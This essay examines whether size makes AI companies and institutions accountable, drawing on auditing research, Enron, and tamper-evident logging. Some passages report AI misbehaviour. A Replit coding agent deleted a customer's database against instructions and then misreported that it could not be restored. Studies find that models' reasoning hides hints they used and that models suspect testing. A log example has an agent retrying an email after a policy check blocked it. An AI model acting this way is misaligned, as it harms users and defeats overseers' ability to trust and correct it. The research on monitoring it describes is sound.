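# Making large AI systems and institutions auditable, and whether size alone makes them accountable

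## What accountability, auditability and scale mean

Accountability is a relation between someone who acts and someone entitled to an explanation of the act. The second party can question and judge the explanation, and the first may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. Ministers are accountable to parliaments in this way, and doctors to their disciplinary tribunals. Such relations are newer and patchier for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the organisations that use it on other people. Some of these companies have become very large. One view is that size itself makes them accountable, because more people watch a big company and it has more to lose. Another is that accountability exists only where somebody designs it.

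OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is watched very closely, yet outsiders cannot check even its user numbers. In July 2026 it announced that its models had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By September it was claiming 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces doubts about this later figure to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI counted signed-in users by their login and everyone else by a browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. It is unclear whether the company still counts this way. Nobody has shown that it manipulated the figure, but there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the figure represents.

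The gap between what a company knows and what it publishes affects safety claims as well as user counts, which matter mainly to advertisers and investors. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found a factor above two plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was not false, but readers of the public report could not learn how close the estimate was to two. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D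 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

### An actor and a forum

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms takes its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Critics of the European Union complained of accountability deficits, and Bovens wanted a way to tell whether a given agency was accountable. He narrowed the word because it had become too loose for that purpose, comparing it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Under his definition, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor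 may face consequences.

The accountability relation has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, how it did it and what resulted, and after a failure it must also explain why. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt either the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which can range from approving the annual accounts to publicly condemning the actor.

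Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include penalties. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because an actor that faces no possible consequences is only passing on information. The consequences need only be possible, so a regulator that has never fined anyone can still hold a company to account if the company believes that it might. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. He counts a minister's resignation as a consequence, as well as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

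The obligation is the hardest part of the definition to apply to AI companies. Bovens allows it to be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The pilot involved real scrutiny, but a company that can decline to take part next time is under a weak obligation. Bovens had similar doubts about public reporting and citizens' panels, where the power to judge and penalise is often missing. He left open, as an empirical question, whether they amount to full accountability.

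Bovens's examples are public bodies, but his definition can also fit a private firm because it does not require delegation. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated authority to the minister, and OpenAI's users delegated nothing comparable. Courts and professional associations did not appoint the people they judge either, yet Bovens counts both as forums. A private firm lacks the chain of delegation from voters to officials, so its forums have to come from law, contracts, public pressure or its own promises.

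### A hiring tool and the people around it

Suppose a supermarket chain rents software that scores job applications and rejects those below a threshold. The firm that built the software is the developer. The supermarket is the deployer, since it uses the software on other people. An applicant the software rejects is the affected person. An auditor is an independent party that examines the software against stated criteria. New York City's law on hiring tools, for instance, requires an audit of whether the software rejects women more often than men. The regulator is a public agency that can demand documents and impose fines.

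The applicant writes to the supermarket and asks why. If the supermarket is free to ignore the letter, the applicant is not a forum. If the applicant instead complains to the regulator, and the regulator takes up the case, the supermarket has to explain what the software scores, why it thought those scores predicted good work, and whether any employee ever looked at the rejections. The regulator can ask for rejection rates by sex and for the settings the supermarket chose. It can find the practice unlawful, fine the supermarket and order it to stop. In Bovens's terms, the supermarket is the actor and the regulator is the forum.

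The auditor can find that the tool rejects too many women and recommend a remedy, but it cannot impose one, so an audit has no force if no regulator, court or customer reads it. Bovens observed a similar dependence in ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose waste but rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. He called this diagonal accountability.

The developer is harder to reach because the applicant has no contract with it, and the supermarket, which must give the explanation, may not know how the software arrives at a score. The developer may in turn depend on another firm, because many applications now run on a large model rented from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. This introduces the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Percy and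 d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that accountability should follow this supply chain. Each firm would answer for its own contribution and, under contract, give the next firm test results, documentation and guarantees. That seems sensible, but the supermarket's explanation is then only as good as the documents it received. If nobody tested the frontier developer's claims, the supermarket will repeat them in good faith and the applicant will be no better off.

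The software itself has none of these roles and cannot pay a fine or lose a job. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the habit of blaming the computer among four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome. An "accountable AI system" can only mean one whose developer and deployer are accountable for it.

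### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Transparency means that outsiders can see information. A forum needs transparency, but Bovens points out that information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. The supermarket could publish its rejection rates every year even if nobody had the standing to ask about them. Similarly, ChatGPT's very large audience of users can leave but cannot compel OpenAI to answer their questions.

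Publication may still change conduct. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put detailed reports on individual schools on the internet. Bovens noted little evidence that many parents acted on them, but local head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. The example applies only in part to an AI developer's reports on its own models, because outside inspectors wrote the school reports.

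People are responsible for an outcome if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it, but someone else may be accountable for it. Cooper and colleagues reduce Bovens's scheme to four questions (who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances), and they include people who did not directly cause the harm among those who can be accountable. A forum may call on a company's officers because of their position, or on the company because it can explain or pay. At the supermarket, a junior recruiter may have set the threshold, but the head of personnel may have to answer for it.

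Legal liability only partly overlaps with accountability. A firm can pay damages in a settlement without explaining anything. It can also owe an explanation for harm that no court would compensate. Cooper and colleagues mention manipulation and some violations of privacy as harms that the law does not yet recognise well. Software companies have long used their terms of service to shed liability, which is another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability.

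Bovens also separates accountability from control. A regulator that forbids the hiring tool in advance is controlling the supermarket, whereas accountability concerns what the supermarket has already done. The two are hard to separate in practice, because people who expect to face questions later tend to behave differently now.

### Auditable and audited

A system or organisation is auditable if an outsider can check claims about it against evidence. The hiring tool is auditable, even if nobody has audited it, as long as the supermarket kept the applications, the scores and a note of which version of the software produced them, and an outsider can obtain all this.

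Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows the difference. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not used it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By November, METR had examined one section of the report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models then in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's earlier review of the February report (2026) was harsher. It found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that had weaknesses in sample size and framing. Readers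 could have found some of these faults themselves, but the judgement about the threshold was much harder to reach without inside access.

An audit can be done even where auditability is poor. The auditor may have only a few days, incomplete records, and no access beyond typing in inputs and reading the outputs. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves given the auditor's access, time and methods, and in this case it is low.

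### Four senses of scale

AI "at scale" can mean the size of the model (roughly how many adjustable numbers it contains and how much computing went into its training). It can also mean the number of users, the size of the organisation in staff, money and departments, or the combined market share of a few firms.

These kinds of scale are easy to confuse because they often grow together, but one can be large while another is small. In July 2026 OpenAI was selling Luna, a low-cost version of its GPT-5.6 model, at a fifth of the price of the best-performing version, and then cut Luna's price by 80 percent. BNN Bloomberg reported that many businesses were moving to less sophisticated models to save money, so a company's most capable model need not be its most used. A hypothetical software firm with thirty employees could sell a hiring tool to a dozen national retailers and sort millions of applications.

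Whether scale brings scrutiny depends on what "large" refers to, so any test of whether large AI companies are more accountable has to define the word first. Having more users plausibly brings more scrutiny, because they will find more faults and some of them will complain. Making a model larger does not add people who might complain, and it gives an inspector more to understand. A large organisation can afford an archive and a compliance department, but its decisions also pass through more people before anyone outside asks about them. A large market share can help or hinder accountability. A regulator can watch four firms more easily than four hundred, but an employer unhappy with its supplier has fewer alternatives, and if many employers rent the same model, one fault may cause all of them to reject the same applicant.

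The number of users also affects how a service can be checked. In July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. To protect privacy, Chatterji and colleagues read none of these messages. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model sort the sample by topic. An outside auditor of a service this size would also have to rely on a sample, and probably on software to classify it.

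### How the mechanisms depend on each other

The usual proposals for making AI accountable are records, transparency reports, external audits, ways to challenge a decision, and sanctions. The later ones mostly depend on the earlier ones. If the supermarket kept only its rejection letters, the applicant cannot show what the score was, the auditor cannot compute rejection rates, and the regulator cannot tell whether the software has changed since. A transparency report makes part of the record public, and the organisation that writes it chooses which part. An auditor can check the report against the record, including the parts the organisation left out. People affected by a decision can use the record, the report and the audit to challenge it and have it changed. Sanctions give the supermarket a reason to act on what the auditor or the applicant has found.

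Auditability also depends on accountability, because a company is more likely to keep honest records if it expects to be questioned about them and penalized for not having them. Not every case goes through every step. One applicant's complaint can lead to an unplanned audit, and METR worked largely from material that Anthropic never published.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose a similar nesting inside companies, from documentation of decisions through internal and external audit to accreditation by an outside body. They argue that no single mechanism is enough, and their example of one used alone is the boards of external observers that some AI companies set up before the era of large language models. In their account, these boards had too little power to change anything inside the companies, so members took their concerns to the public, which further alienated the people inside.

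## Does size alone make institutions and AI systems accountable?

Records, audits and appeals take money and effort, so it matters whether large organisations would behave accountably without them. Some of the best evidence comes from financial auditing, where researchers have compared large and small firms since the 1980s.

### The case for size

Large organisations attract more scrutiny. Journalists, rivals and academics all study OpenAI, and when a product as popular as ChatGPT goes wrong, many users can notice the same fault and compare their experiences. Large organisations also have more to lose. A start-up caught lying can close and reopen under another name, whereas an established company has customers, staff and investors who might leave, and enough money to be worth suing. A large firm can also more easily afford to test products, keep records and answer complaints, because it can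 spread these fixed costs over many customers. Where an industry has only a few firms, a regulator can get to know each of them well.

Auditing offers some support for this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States and reviews some of their audits every year. Its most serious finding is that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors found this in 20 percent of the audits they reviewed at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Outside the global accounting networks, the rate was 52 percent at firms with more than 100 listed clients and 61 percent at firms with fewer. The staff attributed the larger firms' recent improvement to more training, closer supervision and bigger central audit-quality teams, all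 of which cost money.

The comparison is rough, since inspectors choose many audits for review because they look risky. Audit quality also doesn't rise steadily with size. In 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 86 percent of the audits they reviewed at BDO, one of the country's six largest audit firms, compared with 67 percent at the small unaffiliated firms.

Size has so far done less to make AI accountable. The largest AI companies get only middling scores for transparency, and few Fortune 500 companies appear to have published audits of their hiring software. An Indonesian experiment with community monitoring of road projects suggests that attention may not achieve much by itself either.

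### Why a large auditor might be more honest

A company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to overlook problems. In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in detail that reputation gives a large audit firm a stronger reason not to. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it.

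Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her reasoning. An auditor learns a client's business during the first audit, which makes later audits cheaper. Rival firms know this when they bid for a new client, so the winner charges less than the first audit costs and recovers the loss through higher profits in later years. The auditor earns these later profits, which economists call quasi-rents, only while the client stays, so the client can threaten to leave unless the auditor keeps quiet about a problem. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, and they may leave if they learn that it cheated, because its audit opinion would then be worth little to them. Those profits act as a "collateral bond", which the auditor forfeits if somebody exposes the cheating.

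A simplified calculation shows why an auditor with more clients has less reason to cheat when one of them threatens to leave. Suppose the auditor would lose all its clients if it were exposed. Let *w* be the share of its profits that comes from the client making the threat, and *p* the probability of exposure. If the auditor refuses to cheat, it loses that client and keeps 1 − *w* of its profits. If it cheats, it keeps all its profits with probability 1 − *p* and none otherwise, so it keeps 1 − *p* on average. Refusing is more profitable on average whenever *p* is greater than *w*. An auditor with ten equally profitable clients should therefore refuse if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent, and with a thousand such clients the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

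The argument depends on someone being able to check the accounts. If nobody ever can, *p* is zero, and honesty does not pay however many clients the auditor has. A large client base makes a small chance of detection a stronger deterrent, but it does not create that chance, which has to come from other sources such as investors' lawsuits, a regulator or a whistleblower.

Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client, which the argument depends on. They found the connection between the bond and the *discovery* of breaches very vague too. An auditor with more to lose has a clear reason to report the breaches it finds, but it isn't necessarily better at finding them. It may also have more reason to look, but that would need separate evidence.

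The argument carries over to AI developers only where customers are paying for honesty. An auditor's clients pay for a signature that other people believe. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write code is paying for something else and may not leave if OpenAI turns out to have described a risk badly. The argument applies better to outside assessors of AI companies, but there are only a few frontier developers, so an assessor that lived on their fees would depend heavily on each one.

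### Testing the argument

Large auditors tend to have large clients, and large companies may keep better accounts whoever audits them. In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang tried to separate the auditor's effect from the client's. They used propensity-score matching, which estimates from a company's characteristics how likely it was to hire a Big Four auditor, then compares companies with similar estimates but different kinds of auditor. After matching, they found no significant difference between Big Four clients and the rest in managers' use of discretionary accounting entries, which can make profits look better, in the return investors demanded, or in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. The apparent advantage of large auditors seemed to come mostly from their clients' characteristics, especially size, though the researchers warned that they had not settled the question.

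Matching involves many small decisions, such as how similar two companies must be to count as a pair. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, tried random combinations of these decisions, kept those that produced comparable groups, and used four common measures of audit quality. Most combinations showed better audits at the large firms on most of the measures, which makes the 2011 result look fragile. This does not prove that large firms do better audits, because every combination could share the same flaw, for instance if clients of large auditors differ in some way that nobody recorded.

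Acquisitions provide a better test because they can change a company's auditor without the company choosing a new one. *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality* (2019) followed 331 companies that moved to a large auditor because it had bought their old one. Audit quality at these companies improved relative to a comparison group. Mergers among smaller audit firms also produced larger firms but had little effect on quality, so growth alone does not seem to explain the improvement.

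*How Big-4 Firms Improve Audit Quality* compared audit partners' work for the same private companies before and after the partners moved to a Big Four firm, and again found an improvement. Part of the Big Four's overall advantage came from recruitment, since the partners they hired had already been doing better work than their peers. After moving, partners also learned more and faced stronger incentives or closer monitoring. Only the incentives bear much resemblance to DeAngelo's bond, and a firm has to design even those. Large audit firms probably do somewhat better work, but much of the reason is how they hire, train and supervise people.

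An audit firm may have thousands of clients, but the relevant size may be that of the local office, which negotiates with the client and signs the report. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, calculated that the largest client of each of the then Big Five firms accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the total sales of the companies that firm audited. Within a local office, the average client accounted for about 8 percent. If these shares are a fair guide to profits, the chance of exposure must be much higher to make honesty profitable for a partner who cares only about the office than for one who cares about the whole firm.

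Reynolds and Francis tested whether this made offices lenient towards their biggest clients. They checked which of 2,439 American companies in financial difficulty had received a going-concern warning, an auditor's statement that the company may not survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings and often change auditors after one. Yet companies that were large relative to their auditor's office were more likely to receive one. In a wider sample of 6,747 companies, the relatively large clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that offices feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing fees. They pointed out that a claim for a 10 percent fall in the value of General Motors would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm.

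In September 2000 Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was proposing to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. He wrote that there might be reasons to support the rule, but that he had found no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

A little over a year later Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt, and its auditor, the Big Five firm Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. That made Enron one of Andersen's largest clients, but the fees were a small part of the firm's worldwide revenue.

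Andersen advised Enron on a group of financial vehicles called the Raptors, which Enron used to claim that its investments were insured against losses. Real insurance moves a loss to somebody else, but the Raptors owned little except claims on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. With Andersen's agreement, Enron kept almost $1 billion of losses off its income statement in about a year. When the Raptors collapsed in October 2001, Andersen decided that an accounting method it had supported broke the rules, and Enron had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

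According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), a committee of Enron's board investigated and thought Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities, both in its audits and in not telling the board about its concerns. C.E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, replied that Enron was reviewing itself and shifting the blame. He had a point about the committee's independence, but Andersen's relationship with Enron does look like the one DeAngelo worried about. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen had removed a senior partner from overseeing the Enron work. Directors later said they hadn't known.

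As Enron's difficulties became public, Andersen instructed its staff to destroy documents in line with its retention policy, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). A jury convicted the firm. The Court unanimously overturned the conviction, as SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* reported. By then, Andersen had gone out of business and 28,000 people had lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

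Andersen therefore had an enormous bond and forfeited all of it. The threat DeAngelo described was real but did not prevent the conduct. A single failure cannot refute a claim about averages, and large auditors may well be more honest than small ones most of the time. But Andersen's failure counts against Reynolds and Francis's stronger conclusion that existing incentives were enough to keep auditors independent without new regulation. Congress decided otherwise in 2002, when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB.

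The punishment also fell on the wrong people, since most of the 28,000 had presumably never worked on Enron's accounts. Andersen's collapse left four very large audit firms, which now audit companies making up about 80 percent of the value of the US stock market. A regulator would hesitate to destroy another one. Size gives an authority somebody worth punishing, but it can also make the authority reluctant to use the heaviest punishment.

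### Many hands

The quarrel between Enron's board and its auditor is a small example of the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has examined how far an investigator can overcome this problem. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. People in large organisations can find excuses on each of these points.

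One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same thing. In a large organisation this is often true, since employees are easy to replace. But the same excuse would cover every replacement, so no one would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is hard to name the person who caused the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers, but it is easier to find out who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance of a particular lapse does not excuse an executive if any competent executive would expect a crew to cut corners when under pressure to finish quickly.

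Thompson thinks investigators usually stop looking for responsible individuals too early, but he accepts that the harm can be greater than everyone's mistakes added together. Blaming only the organisation doesn't solve the problem, because it treats all members as equally guilty or equally innocent, and individuals bear the consequences anyway.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. He suggests that investigators of a disaster should separate individual errors from faults in the organisation's structure. The organisation should then appoint named overseers to watch the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If the organisation fails again, the overseers would have to answer for not dealing with the weakness, however many people contributed to the failure.

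The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson uses it to show what goes wrong when an inquiry does this. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. The commission attributed the disaster partly to a "failure of imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared". Anyone who wanted to redesign the agencies could not tell from this who had failed to share the information or which jobs needed to change.

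Overseers need to be independent of the organisation but also know it well, and Thompson admits that such knowledge often comes from years inside it and from friendships with colleagues. An overseer who has the duty but not the power to change anything could become a scapegoat. Still, the proposal to appoint overseers helps identify what some AI companies lack. If the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were overseers in Thompson's sense, they would have to explain to someone why they had not asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report.

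Nissenbaum identifies four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as a fact of life, blaming the computer, and disclaiming liability for software. Cooper and colleagues relate each barrier to something a forum needs to know or do. Many hands obscure who caused the harm, treating bugs as inevitable obscures whether anyone was at fault, and blaming the computer obscures who should answer for it. A disclaimer lets a company avoid liability even when everyone knows it is to blame.

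Growth can raise all four barriers to accountability. A larger company or a longer supply chain involves more people. In a very large model, nobody can trace a wrong answer to one faulty line of code, so it is easier to dismiss the answer as ordinary statistical error. A system with more users makes more decisions that front-line staff can blame on the computer. A supplier with a large market share can refuse to negotiate its disclaimers.

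Organisations sometimes make themselves harder to hold accountable. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a writer and former regulatory economist, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that makes a decision appear to come from a rule and leaves the affected person with nobody to argue with. For example, a passenger whose flight has been cancelled complains to a gate employee who cannot depart from the airline's policy, and whoever wrote the policy never hears the complaint. In the supermarket example, the recruiter can tell a rejected applicant that the software made the decision, while the software firm can say that the supermarket chose the threshold.

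Davies thinks organisations need such rules, because the managers of a large airline, for example, cannot consider every passenger individually. Problems arise when an organisation has no way to report bad results to someone who can change the rule. Davies argues mainly from case histories, so he cannot show how much more common accountability sinks are in large organisations than in small ones. A small employer can now acquire an accountability sink cheaply by renting a hiring tool.

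### Large and small countries

Being small does not make an institution accountable. *Population and Politics* (2020), by John Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal, compiles evidence from countries and smaller units, such as electoral districts, on how the number of people in a political unit affects its politics. Smaller communities tend to have higher participation and closer contact between citizens and politicians, while larger ones tend to have more competitive elections, more professional officials and less concentrated power.

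In his earlier research on very small states, Veenendaal found that people often knew their ministers personally and could approach them with a problem. But this familiarity also encouraged ministers to hand out jobs and favours, and it made public criticism risky for anyone whose family depended on the government for work. Citizens of a large country are less likely to meet a minister, but they are more likely to have an organised opposition and a press independent enough to criticise the government.

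These are broad tendencies, and population size may not cause them, because large and small countries differ in many other ways. The comparison with companies is also loose. A bigger electorate gives rival parties more voters to organise, and the winners of an election take over the government and its files. An AI company that gains another hundred million users does not gain an internal opposition with a right to read its test results.

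### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text shows what actually produced the answer, it is a useful record for an inspector, and one might hope that a larger and more articulate model would leave a better one.

An early test pointed the other way. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered or shortened the written reasoning of Anthropic's models and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer regardless, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on what they had written. An innocent explanation for some of this is that a capable model does not need to work through an easy question, just as an adult can multiply seven by eight in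 their head. The result also predates models trained specifically to reason at length, which depend more on their written reasoning when problems are hard.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models questions that contained a hint to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. That experiment did not isolate the effect of size. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer to doing so. They measured how well a second AI model could detect particular behaviour by reading the first one's reasoning. Longer reasoning generally made this easier. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but used more computing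 power overall. A larger model may therefore leave a poorer record of its reasoning than a smaller model of equal ability.

The most recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, AISI researchers had measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. New models differ from old ones in training as well as size, so these findings do not show that size is the cause, but they also do not support the idea that oversight gets easier as models advance. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming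 harder to monitor* (2026) also found that recent models often suspect they are being tested, which makes test results a weaker guide to how they will behave in use.

### Size as a trigger for legal duties

Legislators have mostly treated size as a reason to impose duties. The PCAOB must inspect firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years. Laws on technology companies also tie duties to size, though they do not all use the same measure of it.

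Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated as "very large". It must then assess the risks its service creates for society, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Act therefore does not rely on a platform's large audience to make it accountable.

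The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The developer may try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

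California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, bases developers' duties on the size of both the model and the organisation. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

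Such thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the computing power before training begins, and a small company avoids costs that might put it out of business. But they measure danger only indirectly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a model trained with little computing may have far more users than one trained with a lot. The hypothetical software firm with thirty employees, whose hiring tool sorts millions of applications, would probably fall below all of these thresholds. To cover that firm, a law has to set its rules by what the software does. The AI Act also does this, classing hiring software as high-risk whatever the size of the company that sells it.

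### When the overseer changes

Size gives an overseer public attention, resources that it can order a company to spend, and a target that can pay a fine. The Big Four's recent history suggests that much still depends on the overseer. In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported that the Big Four's rate of serious deficiencies had dropped from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year. EY's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in the 2025 inspections. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

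CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raised another possibility, that the inspections themselves had changed. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms see draft findings before publication and can ask the board to change them. A year earlier, the PCAOB had published a staff analysis explaining an improvement, but it did not explain this much larger one. There was about a 1 in 6,000 chance that EY's improvement came only from which audits the inspectors happened to pick, so either the audits or the inspections had probably changed.

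The blog's author is sceptical of the firms' account but concedes that any answer is speculative. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, also improved, though inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of their audits. Better auditing could explain the improvement, but so could a more lenient regulator. The draft findings might show which explanation is right, but the law keeps them confidential. Audit firms may show them to the audit committees of the companies they audit, and Congress could probably demand them, but an ordinary investor cannot.

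## Logs and records that reveal tampering

An overseer needs records, whether it is strict or lenient. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a mortgage unsuited to their income. To find out what went wrong, the bank has to know which version of the model was running at the time, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. Many organisations keep this information in several places, such as configuration files, experiment-tracking software and email threads, and struggle to put the pieces in order afterwards.

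### What a log has to hold

A log is a record of events that software writes as they happen. The supermarket's hiring tool would need entries like this one for an outsider to reconstruct a rejection:

| Item | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Which rules applied that day |
| Model version | Scoring model 3.2 | Whether the software has changed since |
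| Configuration | Reject below 60 | What the supermarket chose for itself |
| Input | The application as the software received it | Whether part of it was missing or garbled |
| Output | Score 57, rejected | What the software decided |
| Tools used | A query to a register of forklift licences, and the reply | Whether the mistake came from another system |
| Authorisation | The recruiter who approved the rejections | Whether a person was involved, and who |

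The entry on tools matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log from which an investigator can tell that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked or what data came back. Missing context can also mislead. If an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt, a log of the successful attempt alone makes the agent look obedient. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a log does not record approvals, nobody can use it to check whether a person approved each payment, even if it contains millions of other events.

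An agent's later explanation is a poor substitute for a log. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, after the customer had told it not to touch live data. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it himself. The paper argues that logs should record an agent's actual tool calls as it makes them.

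### Chains and trees of fingerprints

The supermarket could still edit its log before the regulator arrives. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable by using hash functions, which turn any text or file into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole film. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two inputs with the same fingerprint.

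In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the entry, *h*<sub>i</sub> its fingerprint and H the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier fingerprint. Suppose the software wrongly rejected an applicant who scored 63, and the supermarket later changes the score in entry 500 to 53. The altered entry no longer produces the stored fingerprint. If the supermarket replaces that fingerprint too, entry 501 no longer matches, because its fingerprint was computed from the old one. Replacing the fingerprint of entry 501 causes the same mismatch in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

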